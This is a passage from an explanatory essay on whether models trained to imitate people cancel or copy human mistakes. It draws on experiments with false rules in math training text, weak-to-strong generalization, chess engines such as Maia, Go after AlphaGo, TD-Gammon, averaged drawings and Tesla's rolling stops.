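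In the version with random errors, a program replaced a step with a plausible mistake. For example, the last step in simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x might give 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version, every solution to a given type of problem used the same false rule. One rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5. Krestnikov trained models of four sizes from scratch on each version, with four runs per size.

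To score a model, Krestnikov compared the probability it gave to the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong ones:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error program could have written for the problem, whether or not it did. The random version had an average of 12 possible wrong solutions per problem. Since half of the solutions in the training text were correct, a model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%, however many forms the errors could take. The next table gives this share and the accuracy of greedy choice on test problems.

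| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule | Greedy accuracy, random errors | Greedy accuracy, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions scored nine points above neutral against random errors and slightly below neutral against a consistent false rule. The second score was below neutral because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to have higher probabilities. Among problems whose solutions had equal length, the correct solutions' share was 49.3%.

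Small models give some probability to solutions that never appeared in their training text, and the score counts all of it against the correct solution. The very low shares of the smaller models therefore do not mean that they gave higher probability to false solutions than to correct ones. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on related problems with no false solutions. The share should then have been 100%. It was 99.7% for the largest of the four models but only 64.1% for the smallest.

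Unpredictable errors faded in two ways in this experiment. First, training moved about nine percentage points of probability from the wrong solutions to the correct one. A perfect fit to the mixture would not do this, and the cause is still unknown. Second, greedy choice selects only the most probable solution, which removes scattered errors because each is less probable than the correct solution, whereas a single false rule can be just as probable.

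The greedy results by type of problem fit this explanation, except for multi-step arithmetic, which the models never solved. After training on random errors, the largest models solved 79.5% of differentiation problems, 70.4% of factoring problems and 61.0% of equations. After training on false rules, they solved 56.5%, 38.3% and 45.7%. These average about 47%, close to what a near tie between a true and a false rule would produce.

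#### Changing the number of errors

Krestnikov also increased the number of random errors per problem. With one, two and four wrong solutions for each correct one, the neutral scores are 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The largest models scored 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. The correct solution lost probability as errors became more common, but it stayed above its share of the training text, and its lead did not shrink. This agrees with the older results on mislabelled images.

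The smallest models preferred a consistent false rule even when it had only a modest majority in training. When it produced 60% of the solutions, they preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it produced 80%, they preferred it in 90%. Consistent errors had a similar effect in a test on ordinary text from Wikipedia. When half of the training paragraphs consistently replaced each name with another, such as "France" with "Japan", models preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

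### Making the pattern of errors learnable

Unlike random errors, a single false rule is predictable to the model and produces only one wrong answer per problem. Krestnikov separated these two properties in a later experiment by keeping the same set of possible wrong answers for scoring and changing only how wrong answers were selected from that set for the training text.

Each wrong answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus an offset. In the learnable version, the offset came from a fixed table of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem decided which entry to use. For instance, whenever that number ended in 3, the written answer might be 7 too high. In other versions the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, on a calculation with all the numbers in the problem, or on chance. The models had 418 million parameters or more, and Krestnikov tested them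 on new problems. These are the results at 474 million parameters:

| What determined the wrong answer | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| A calculation with all the numbers, which the models never learned | 54.8% |
| Three digits | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |
| One false rule for all problems | 49.9% |

The first two rows support the idea that "random" means random to the learner. In the second row, anyone who knew the calculation could have predicted every wrong answer from the problem, but the models could not, and they scored the same as when the errors were due to chance. When a single digit determined the error, the models learned part of the pattern, and the correct answer's share fell below 50%.

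Predictability explains the middle rows less well. The models had hardly learned the patterns that depended on two or three digits, so if predictability were all that mattered, their scores should have been closer to 55%. Those versions drew their wrong answers from the table of ten, while the versions in the first two rows drew from a larger set, which may have affected the scores.

Despite the score of 43.4%, greedy choice would probably still have picked the correct answer in most cases. The correct answer held 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected. Together, these averages suggest that roughly a quarter of the probability went to the selected wrong answer and a third to the other wrong answers. The models may also have been less sure of the arithmetic, which would partly explain the low score. Krestnikov cannot rule this out, because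 the random and learnable versions used different problems and the model files no longer exist.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov made stronger claims and relied on pairwise scores, which measure how often a model rates the correct solution better than a single wrong one. Scattered errors raise these scores because each wrong solution then has only a small part of the probability. In the main experiment at 86 million parameters, the pairwise score against random errors was 87.4%, or 37.4 points above chance, but the share was only 9 points above neutral.

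Krestnikov originally argued that training should favour true rules because they compress better. One compact rule covers every correct solution, while scattered errors need a longer description. The main evidence came from training texts with several false rules, one of which was chosen at random for each problem. When the number of false rules went from one to two, the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, but the new measure hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second false rule had split the probability of error between two wrong answers without moving any of it to the correct one.

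A second test used a single false rule that needed a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If compression were the cause, longer tables should have put the false rule at a greater disadvantage. With longer tables, the correct solution gained against the one wrong answer in the text, from 55.6% to 71.8%. But against all the answers the table could produce, its share fell from 55.6% with one number to between 51% and 53% with more. The models had not learned the longer tables and were spreading their probability over the entries.

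Krestnikov therefore withdrew three claims. The first was that models favour the truth more strongly when the false alternative is more complicated. The second was that models of every size favour the truth, but the smaller models in the main experiment showed no such preference on the new measure. The third was that models actively preferred simple false rules, but that apparent preference turned out to reflect the shorter solutions.

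The false rule with a one-number table still doesn't fit this explanation. It was completely consistent, yet the correct solution beat it at every model size, with a share of 62.6% in the smallest model and 55.6% in the largest. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that should matter. In another experiment, cross-checks between types of problem raised the smallest models' preference for the truth over consistent false rules from 47% to 71% of pairs, though Krestnikov did not check this result with the better measure. Perhaps models are less likely to learn a consistent error when it conflicts with other parts of the text.

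Programs generated the errors in all these experiments, whereas human errors are rarely perfectly random or perfectly consistent. The corn judges, for example, tended to give length too much weight, but each judge was also inconsistent. Krestnikov's results show what happens near the two extremes, in models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Do larger models learn more of the human error?

A larger model can express more complicated patterns, so it leaves a smaller remainder e. A flexible network fitted to Goldberg's clinicians could learn meaningful combinations of scores that the weighted sums, with only eleven weights each, missed. It could also learn the clinicians' complicated mistakes, which the weighted sums had left out along with the noise.

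Krestnikov's larger models show no clear trend with size. Between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share stayed between 54.5% and 56.8% against random errors, between 49.3% and 50.7% against one false rule, and between 43.1% and 44.7% when one digit determined the error. The calculation that smaller models could not learn was also too hard for the models with 3.08 billion parameters, but these saw less than half of their training text on average, so longer training might have changed the result. The model's design may also matter, since a different type of network with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2% against random errors.

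In a related study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large language models on answers from smaller, less accurate ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a model more capable than themselves. The large models usually became more accurate than their supervisors. They also repeated their supervisors' errors less often than smaller models trained the same way, although their size should have made those errors easier to copy.

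The equation for experts and formulas also helps to explain this result, with the supervisor as the expert and the student as the formula. If the remainder e is unrelated to the truth, the student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by the variance of e, which is the average squared disagreement between them. A student that matches its supervisor perfectly therefore does no better than the supervisor. The equation is exact only for models fitted by regression, but the same reasoning suggests why the large models did well. They had already learned a lot about the tasks in pre-training, so they could pick up the correct answers more easily than a small model's particular mistakes.

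Burns and colleagues warned that a large language model may predict human supervisors' mistakes much better than those of a small model, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. More capacity and more pre-training could then make human errors easier to imitate. Their experiments did not settle this, because they used models as supervisors.

Even a very large model can't predict a slip if nothing in the recorded situation correlates with it. But many slips that seem random have causes, and larger models can detect fainter signs of them. If an admissions officer becomes harsher late in the afternoon, a small model may treat the change as noise. A larger one could infer it from the order of the files and learn to be harsher with applicants near the bottom of the pile.

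## Chess, Go and backgammon

In chess, Go and backgammon, researchers have good standards for identifying mistakes. Chess programs have played better than any human since at least 2005, so researchers can use one to grade every move by a person or a model. Computers have completely solved chess positions with only a few pieces. In Go and backgammon, programs that learned by playing against themselves provide a standard that depends little on human habits. Researchers can therefore train a model on people's moves alone, then check which of their mistakes it repeats.

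Chess also has a standard measure of strength, the rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. On Lichess, the free website that supplied the games for most of the chess experiments below, the mean rating in 2020 was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

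### A committee of 1100-rated players

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained the original nine versions of Maia on 12 million Lichess games each. Each version learned from players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1199 up to 1900 to 1999. Maia uses the position and the last six moves by each side to predict a person's next move. It then chooses greedily, playing the move with the highest predicted probability without looking ahead.

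Maia's developers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia plays above the rating band it was trained on because it makes the move that players in that band would typically make. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, who average out their idiosyncratic mistakes but still blunder in human ways.

Three of the versions, Maia 1100, Maia 1500 and Maia 1900, play on Lichess under their own accounts, so their ratings can be compared with their training bands. The table uses their Lichess profiles, with a second figure for Maia 1900 from another copy of its profile.

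| Version | Ratings of the players it learned from | Its own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1100–1199 | 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid, 1582 in classical |
| Maia 1500 | 1500–1599 | 1657 in bullet, 1662 in rapid |
| Maia 1900 | 1900–1999 | 1644 and 1686 in blitz |

Maia 1100 fits the developers' claim easily, and Maia 1500 fits it by a smaller margin. Maia 1900 doesn't fit it, since its blitz rating is more than 200 points below that of the weakest players in its training data. The first and last training bands are 800 points apart, but the blitz ratings of the programs trained on them differ by only about 210 to 250.

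One plausible reason is that weak players make more scattered mistakes, so a vote among them can remove more errors. Strong players also owe more of their strength to calculating several moves ahead, which Maia doesn't do.

Maia 1100's advantage doesn't come entirely from its committee, however. The developers left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because players short of time move almost at random. People lose games and rating points through such moves, but Maia never learned them. It also doesn't get tired. Ratings depend on the opponents too. Maia 1100 is rated 150 points higher in classical chess than in blitz, although its human opponents have more time to think in classical games.

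Programs can be compared more fairly when they play the same population. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) compared two programs in blitz games on Lichess. One was Maia, in the version closest to each opponent's rating. The other was the paper's own model, Allie, which receives a rating as part of its input and imitates players of that strength. Against players rated around 1100, Maia performed like a 1251-rated player. Allie performed like a 1134-rated player when it imitated players of the opponent's strength and sampled its moves at temperature 1.

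This is roughly what the theory predicts, since the model that sampled stayed close to its demonstrators and the one that chose greedily did better. But the advantage of about 150 points is less than half of what Maia 1100's blitz rating suggests, and Maia and Allie differ in more than how they choose moves.

Against players rated around 2500, Allie performed at only 2136 when it sampled moves as a 2500-rated player, and at 2260 when it always chose the move it rated most probable. The second method, which works like a vote among strong players, therefore helped, but it didn't make up for what the network had failed to learn from them. When Allie searched ahead, for longer in positions where it predicted a person would think longer, it performed at 2528.

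### Beating the best player in the data

All of Maia's training games came from players of similar strength. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper *Transcendence* provided the theory of low temperature, used their chess experiment to ask the harder question of whether a model could beat the strongest player in its training data.

Three models with 50 million parameters each were trained to continue the written record of Lichess games from January to October 2023, one character at a time. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models had no access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games at each setting, 100 against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

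At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always plays the move it rates most probable, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 was therefore about 500 points stronger than its best demonstrators, enough to score roughly 95% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1300 was about 200 points stronger than its best demonstrators. The third model did not outperform the strongest players in its data.

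To find the source of the improvement, the researchers took 100 games that the weakest-trained model played against Stockfish's lowest level. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives from it at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Chose Stockfish's best move | Chose one of Stockfish's five best moves |
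|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain of about two percentage points per move was unevenly spread. In most positions the temperature hardly mattered, but in a few, lowering it raised the chance of winning by more than five points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then make one serious mistake at a critical moment. Greedy choice can avoid that mistake if different players make different mistakes there.

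Even at the lowest temperature, the model missed Stockfish's first choice seven times out of ten. Some of these moves were probably almost as good, but others may have been errors that many weak players make.

### Slips, habits and the size of the model

The 500-point gain is strong evidence that errors cancelled, but the experiment doesn't show which kind of error. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity among players. But their theory also covers a single inconsistent expert, so the model could have improved even if every 1000-rated player had the same habits and was equally prone to random slips.

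Researchers could separate the two by varying the number of players while holding the players' strength and the number of games constant. The chess experiment did not include this comparison, but Abreu and colleagues varied the number of experts in their later simulation, where they could make every expert's errors independent.

Work on individual players gives a rough idea of how much habits matter. Further training on one person's games raises Maia's accuracy in predicting that person's moves by four to five percentage points, according to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on a chess program that combines human predictions with search. This takes at least 5,000 games, and with about 1,000 the standard Maia is often better. Players therefore have habits that set them apart from others at their level, and other programs can recognise them by their moves. But after this training, Maia still fails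 to predict most of the moves it missed before. Many of those moves are equally good alternatives, so the figures don't measure mistakes directly.

The third model's failure to improve also has two explanations. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to less diverse data. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but the same is not true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. They measured how much players' choices varied in each dataset and found the least variation in the one with the highest cap.

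They could only measure this in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, which gave about 3,000 positions per dataset from openings, early middlegames and endgames. After about move 16, most positions are unique until the endgame, so the measure leaves out much of the stage where players have to find moves for themselves. It also counts diversity that isn't error, as when players divide equally between two good opening moves and there is no mistake to remove.

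The other explanation is that a model of this size, playing without a board, cannot get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from. All three models ended near that level, as they would if there were such a ceiling. The apparent gain would then shrink as the cap rose, even if the data were equally diverse. Training a model of the same size on much stronger players would test this. Allie reached 2260 by imitation with greedy choice, but it has seven times as many parameters and learned from players of all strengths.

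Comparing a model with the cap also understates its improvement over the players it imitates. Each dataset includes everyone below its cap, so the average player in the third dataset was rated below 1500. A model that matches the best of those players still plays better than the typical player.

A low temperature can also remove mistakes that the model did not learn from people, such as losing track of a piece. Removing these mistakes alone would only bring the model back to its demonstrators' level, so it cannot explain a 500-point lead over them, but it could explain part of the difference between high and low temperatures.

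Zhang and colleagues rated their models indirectly. They first rated Stockfish's levels by having them play Maia on Lichess, then rated their models by having them play Stockfish, so any distortion in Maia's ratings also affects the models' ratings. The models also play without the time pressure that lowers human ratings. These problems could explain some of the lead, though probably not all 500 points.

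Lower temperatures also improved the same group's reading-comprehension results, but these are weaker evidence about diversity among people. The researchers used SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and scored the answers both by exact wording and by meaning. The language models, which had between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, had learned from general text by unknown numbers of people, so nobody can trace the improvement to differences between writers.

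### Predicting the exact blunder

Maia also reproduces some human blunders, which shows that they are not entirely random. When people made terrible mistakes, such as leaving their queen to be captured, Maia predicted the exact move about a quarter of the time. A random guess among 30 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. *Introducing Maia* (Maia Chess, 2020) explains that human play could instead have been a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players blundering more often, in which case nobody could have predicted the blunders.

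Maia always plays the move it predicts, so whenever it correctly predicts a blunder, it would have made the same blunder. Playing the most probable move avoided at most three quarters of the terrible mistakes in the test games, and in some of those cases Maia may have chosen a different bad move.

In one position on the Maia developers' website, White can advance a pawn to attack the black queen or capture with the same pawn. The advance is tempting but loses most of White's large advantage if Black replies correctly. The four versions of Maia trained on players rated 1100 to 1499 play the advance, while the five trained on stronger players play the capture. A committee of 1300-rated players would therefore get this position wrong, however large it was.

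McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained separate networks to predict blunders, defined as moves that reduce the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, the best network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the position, and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. With this extra information, the network could predict mistakes that looked random from the board alone.

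Predictions were more accurate for groups. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, another network correctly predicted 76.9% of the time whether more than a tenth of players would blunder. The researchers suggest that combining many people's decisions reduces noise. Even where more than a tenth of players blunder, a model that imitates them may still play well, because most of them may find the same good move.

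Newer models predict human moves somewhat better. Maia's best version matched about 53% of moves in 2020, and Allie matched 55.7% in 2024. *Amadeus* (2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3, which *Matilda* describes as the most accurate predictor of human moves. Newer models can therefore predict some of the behaviour that earlier models treated as noise. Allie's developers found that doubling their model's size made little difference and concluded that the number of available games was the main limit. Maia Chess now offers a version that can imitate players at any rating from 600 to 2600, and says it shows common human biases.

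### Positions where stronger players do worse

Developers can often, but not always, avoid a mistake like the tempting pawn advance by choosing stronger demonstrators. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studies chess positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the result of perfect play. It can therefore define a blunder exactly, as a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The data include 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by leading tournament players.

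The share of legal moves that were blunders predicted players' errors better than their skill did. Among amateurs, raising this share by 20 percentage points increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating from 1800 to 1200. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often when 90% of their legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

A simple formula matched the average pattern well. It treats every sound move as c times as likely as every blunder, where c is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players:

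chance of a blunder = blunders / (c × sound moves + blunders)

Suppose an amateur has ten legal moves and only one is sound. The chance of a blunder is 9/(15 + 9), or 37.5%. A model that imitates such players and always picks the most likely move would never blunder here, because the sound move has a probability of 62.5% and each blunder only about 4%. Positions that are hard only because they offer many wrong moves therefore do not cause the model to err. It errs in positions where players agree on a particular wrong move, which the formula cannot represent because it spreads errors evenly.

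Some common positions depart from the average pattern. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan looked at exact positions that occurred thousands of times in the amateurs' games. In most of their examples, stronger players made fewer mistakes. In several, skill made no difference, and in several others the error rate rose with rating. In this last group of positions, the players had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they had nothing to gain by deliberately giving up the win.

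The paper calls these positions surprising. Perhaps stronger players apply a rule that usually works in similar endgames but fails in these. Whatever the cause, a model trained only on stronger players would assign the blunder a higher probability. It would play the blunder only if one wrong move became more popular than any sound one. The rise in errors alone doesn't show that this happened.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

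Professional Go players have studied the same openings together for centuries, so they have had many opportunities to pick up each other's errors. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. The games began with 256 different combinations of the first two moves, counting mirror images as one, but the eight most common accounted for 90% of games. Earlier work by Beheim and others suggests that players choose moves partly for their popularity, even after accounting for how well the moves have performed.

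One respected player's verdict can also change how everyone plays. Around 1990 a particular eighth move was becoming more popular, and players who used it won a respectable share of their games. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the century's strongest Go players, called it poor, and it disappeared from professional play. Whether a model learned the move would therefore depend on whether its training games came from just before the verdict or after it. The move's popularity and later disappearance don't prove whether it was a mistake.

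Self-play later provided a more independent check on human judgment. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In online games at the turn of 2017, a later version often invaded a corner very early at the 3-3 point. Teachers had long discouraged this because the invader gains a small territory in the corner but makes the opponent stronger outside it. Professionals soon adopted the early invasion. A model trained to imitate their earlier games would have given it a very low probability, and lowering the temperature would have made it even rarer.

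The same applies to AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* repeats the program's estimate that there was a one in 10,000 chance a human would have played it.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself. To compare this with imitation, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The imitating network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero defeated the player built on it within a day of training. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero later won by 89 games to 11 against Master, a version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0.

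Shared human errors probably contributed to the first result, since better prediction of human moves came with weaker play, but they may not explain the whole difference. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its games and from its own search, so it could acquire skills that no human had. The match against Master is weaker evidence about imitation, because Master had also improved through self-play.

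#### How human players changed

If professionals had made only separate, random mistakes, a strong program would have had no common errors to correct. *Computers and chess masters* reviews what happened when such programs became available. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of professional Go moves was fairly stable until a strong free program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved more. Shin and colleagues used Korean military service as a natural experiment. Players in the army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

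Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professionals had also begun to play more new moves, and that novelty was associated with better decisions after the programs arrived. This suggests that players had been overlooking the same good moves. The programs could also have helped each player correct individual weaknesses, so the two-point improvement does not measure shared error.

These studies use Go programs to judge quality, which creates another problem. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched such a program's choices much more often since 2017. If players copied the program's choices in positions where several moves are equally good, agreement would rise even if they corrected no errors. Measuring quality by the estimated chance of winning reduces this problem, but the estimates still come from the program.

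A chess program's preference between two moves can vary greatly from one training run to another. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* examines how DeepMind's self-taught chess program chooses between two replies in the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening. Many experts now consider the replies equally good, although they long thought that one of them, the Berlin Defence, was slightly worse. In four training runs, AlphaZero gave the Berlin Defence initial probabilities of 5.5%, 92.8%, 88.9% and 7.7%. Someone who had only the network from the first run might have concluded that the Berlin Defence was a mistake.

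In Go, the first moves changed less than one might expect from AlphaGo's reputation. Beheim found a sharp shift in the mix of openings in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no major new family of openings appeared. This could mean that the programs rated most of the moves people already played as good. However, the analysis concentrates on the first two moves, so it cannot show changes later in the game, such as the early corner invasion.

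### TD-Gammon's opening moves

In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM developed TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself and adjusting its estimates according to who won. It surpassed his earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from moves chosen by a human expert.

In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro describes how TD-Gammon changed expert opinion about some opening rolls in backgammon. With rolls such as 4-1, strong players usually placed a single piece on an important point near their home, hoping to secure it on the next turn, but the opponent could hit the piece first and send it back to the start. TD-Gammon preferred to move one of the rearmost pieces forward one step, which is less risky. Experts analysed the alternatives further and largely adopted its choice. A program that imitated the leading players of the 1980s would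 have copied their opening too.

Backgammon players knew the results of their games, but dice make results a poor guide to small mistakes. If experts tried each of two opening moves in 10,000 games, chance alone would typically shift the difference in winning rates by about 0.7 percentage points, so a real difference of half a percentage point could easily go unnoticed. TD-Gammon could play far more games than any person, and its estimates combined what it learned from many similar positions. Later computer analysis supported TD-Gammon's choice for an opening roll of 4-1, but found the old and new moves about equally good for 2-1.

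## Driving and robot control

Drivers and people who operate robots can make mistakes in carrying out a decision as well as in making it, whereas a chess move is carried out exactly as the player chose it. They may steer unsteadily, brake late, or close a gripper beside a cup instead of around it. These control errors mostly vary from one attempt to the next. Other faults, such as rolling past a stop sign at an empty junction, are habits that most drivers share.

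### Averaging out an unsteady hand

Gingold, Vouga and colleagues (2012), in *Diamonds From the Rough*, tested whether averaging removes physical clumsiness. Three people drew four sets of 20 smiley faces on a phone or tablet, with one person drawing a set on each device. Every face had four strokes, so the researchers could place 100 evenly spaced points along each stroke and average the positions of matching points. They showed each set and its average to 100 online raters and asked them to choose the most beautiful face. The average won the most votes in all four sets.

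Averages of several people's drawings did no better than averages of one person's. Averaging twenty attempts by one person was enough to smooth out the jitter, but it kept that person's style, such as a head whose outline never quite closed. Averaging across several people smoothed out these personal habits too.

Singing gave a similar result. Three people each sang "Happy Birthday" ten times while listening to a backing track. For most notes, the average pitch was at least as close to the correct pitch as the best single recording. Singers were flat about as often as sharp, so their errors cancelled. Gingold and colleagues left the problem of singers who are always flat or always sharp to later work.

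In the third experiment, 50 online workers shaded a picture of a pear, and 23 of them filled it with one shade of grey. The researchers judged the combined picture clearly better than any single one, though they didn't ask raters this time. The mean of the pictures had some paint outside the pear's outline, because a few stray strokes can shift a mean. The median, which takes the middle value at each point, had no paint outside the outline.

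These averages all needed attempts that lined up. The singers kept to the same tempo, the shaders started from the same outline, and the faces had matching strokes. Averaging also works for drivers who wobble around the same line, but not for those who pass an obstacle on different sides.

### Tesla's rolling stop

In the United States, drivers must stop completely at a stop sign, even when nobody else is there. In a rolling stop, the driver slows down, looks and carries on.

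Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. From October 2020, a test version could roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign. Tesla described the feature in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The car could pass through at up to 5.6 mph if the driver had enabled the feature, visibility was good, every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the system detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

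After two meetings with the agency in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature through a software update. The company knew of no related crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). The feature matched a common human habit, but engineers had programmed it; the cars had not learned it from people.

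Tesla then moved to a system that learns from human driving. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, describes a live video in which Musk tested version 12. Musk said the system had no line of code for stopping at stop signs and had learned from videos of people driving. At one junction the car slowed at the stop sign, drove over the painted line and continued without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, said the company's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

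An imitation learner would probably roll instead of stopping if nearly all its demonstrators did. But one test drive can't show why the car failed to stop, especially since Tesla had already trained it to do so.

### How many drivers stop

Tesla's figure is lower than every independent count below. The first six come from *Stop Sign Compliance*, a review on an Arizona cycling-law website. It covers studies by Feest, McKelvie, Trinkaus and Lebbon, and counts from Portland and Gwinnett County, Georgia. The other two come from NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, which filmed more than 2,300 vehicles, and *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations*, a study by the advocacy group Bicycle Colorado that used automated cameras.

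| Count | Drivers counted | Full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Feest, 1968 | Those with no cross traffic | 15% |
| McKelvie, 1986 | Those with no cross traffic | 24.1% |
| Trinkaus, 1997 | Those with no cross traffic, at four residential junctions | 1% |
| Lebbon and colleagues, 2007 | Those with no cross traffic | 4.6% |
| Gwinnett County, 1997 | Those at all-way stops | 7.4% |
| Portland, 2006–2007 | Motorists in general | 22% |
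| NBC Connecticut | All vehicles filmed at five junctions | About 24% |
| Bicycle Colorado | All vehicles observed at stop signs | 55.5% "properly" stopped |

Different definitions of a stop probably explain part of the gap. McKelvie counted a stop only if the car stood still for two seconds, which is stricter than the law. Other observers judged by eye, and traffic engineers have a separate category, "practically stopped", for cars moving at up to 3 mph, which are hard to tell from stationary ones. A car's own sensors can detect the difference. Tesla's figure may also cover different roads and drivers, and Kothari doesn't give the company's definition of a stop.

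A model that takes the most common action would roll through whether 0.5% or 24% of its demonstrators stopped, but it would stop if the share matched Bicycle Colorado's figure. A model that samples its actions would stop as often as its demonstrators did, so the exact percentage matters.

Averaging drivers' lowest speeds at a junction would not produce a legal stop unless every driver stopped. A singer's flat notes can offset the sharp ones, but a car's speed cannot fall below zero, so nothing offsets the drivers who roll through. If a quarter of drivers stop and the rest slow only to 5 mph, the average is 3.75 mph, which is still a rolling stop.

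The habit is also predictable from what a driver can see. McKelvie found that most drivers stopped when another vehicle was nearby but slowed without stopping when the road seemed clear. In a 1981 study of 66 junctions, which *Stop Sign Compliance* also summarises, Mounce found more violations where the main road was quiet, particularly if drivers had an unobstructed view. A model with cameras receives the same visual information, so it could learn to roll in the same situations. Tesla's engineers had written much the same situations into their seven conditions.

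Drivers may also pick up the habit from each other. Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior* reports that drivers were significantly less likely to stop when the car in front had not stopped, but seeing it stop made no difference. If drivers copy only bad examples, compliance should fall over time. Trinkaus found that full stops fell from about 37% to 1% over 17 years. But the signs at the four junctions in that study were meant to discourage speeding and through traffic, and drivers tend to ignore signs they consider unnecessary.

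### Choosing which drivers to copy

Tesla trained its learned system on its customers' driving only when they "handled a situation well", the engineer Dhaval Shroff explains in a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted by Greenspun. Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched and graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". By early 2023, the project had analysed 10 million frames of video.

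Grading adds an outside standard that pure imitation lacks. It should work well against late braking and swerving, since these look wrong to most people. It may work less well against habits that the graders share. A passenger could easily give five stars to a driver who rolled smoothly through an empty junction, so graders may approve rolling stops unless someone tells them to check for full ones.

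Keeping only the videos of full stops would also leave few examples. If Elluswamy's figure applied to the training videos, a million approaches to a stop sign would include only 5,000 full stops. Developers who kept all the videos would have to count each full stop 199 times to balance the two behaviours. Musk did not explain how Tesla taught the system to stop, but the graders' general preference for good driving was evidently not enough to satisfy regulators.

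### The regulatory position

After the rolling-stop recall, US regulators continued to treat incomplete stops as a safety defect. In February 2023 they pressed Tesla into recalling all 362,758 cars with the FSD test software (Fortune, 2023). The reasons included incomplete stops at stop signs, driving straight on from turn-only lanes and failing to follow speed limits. This was before version 12, so the cars still ran on hundreds of thousands of lines of programmed instructions.

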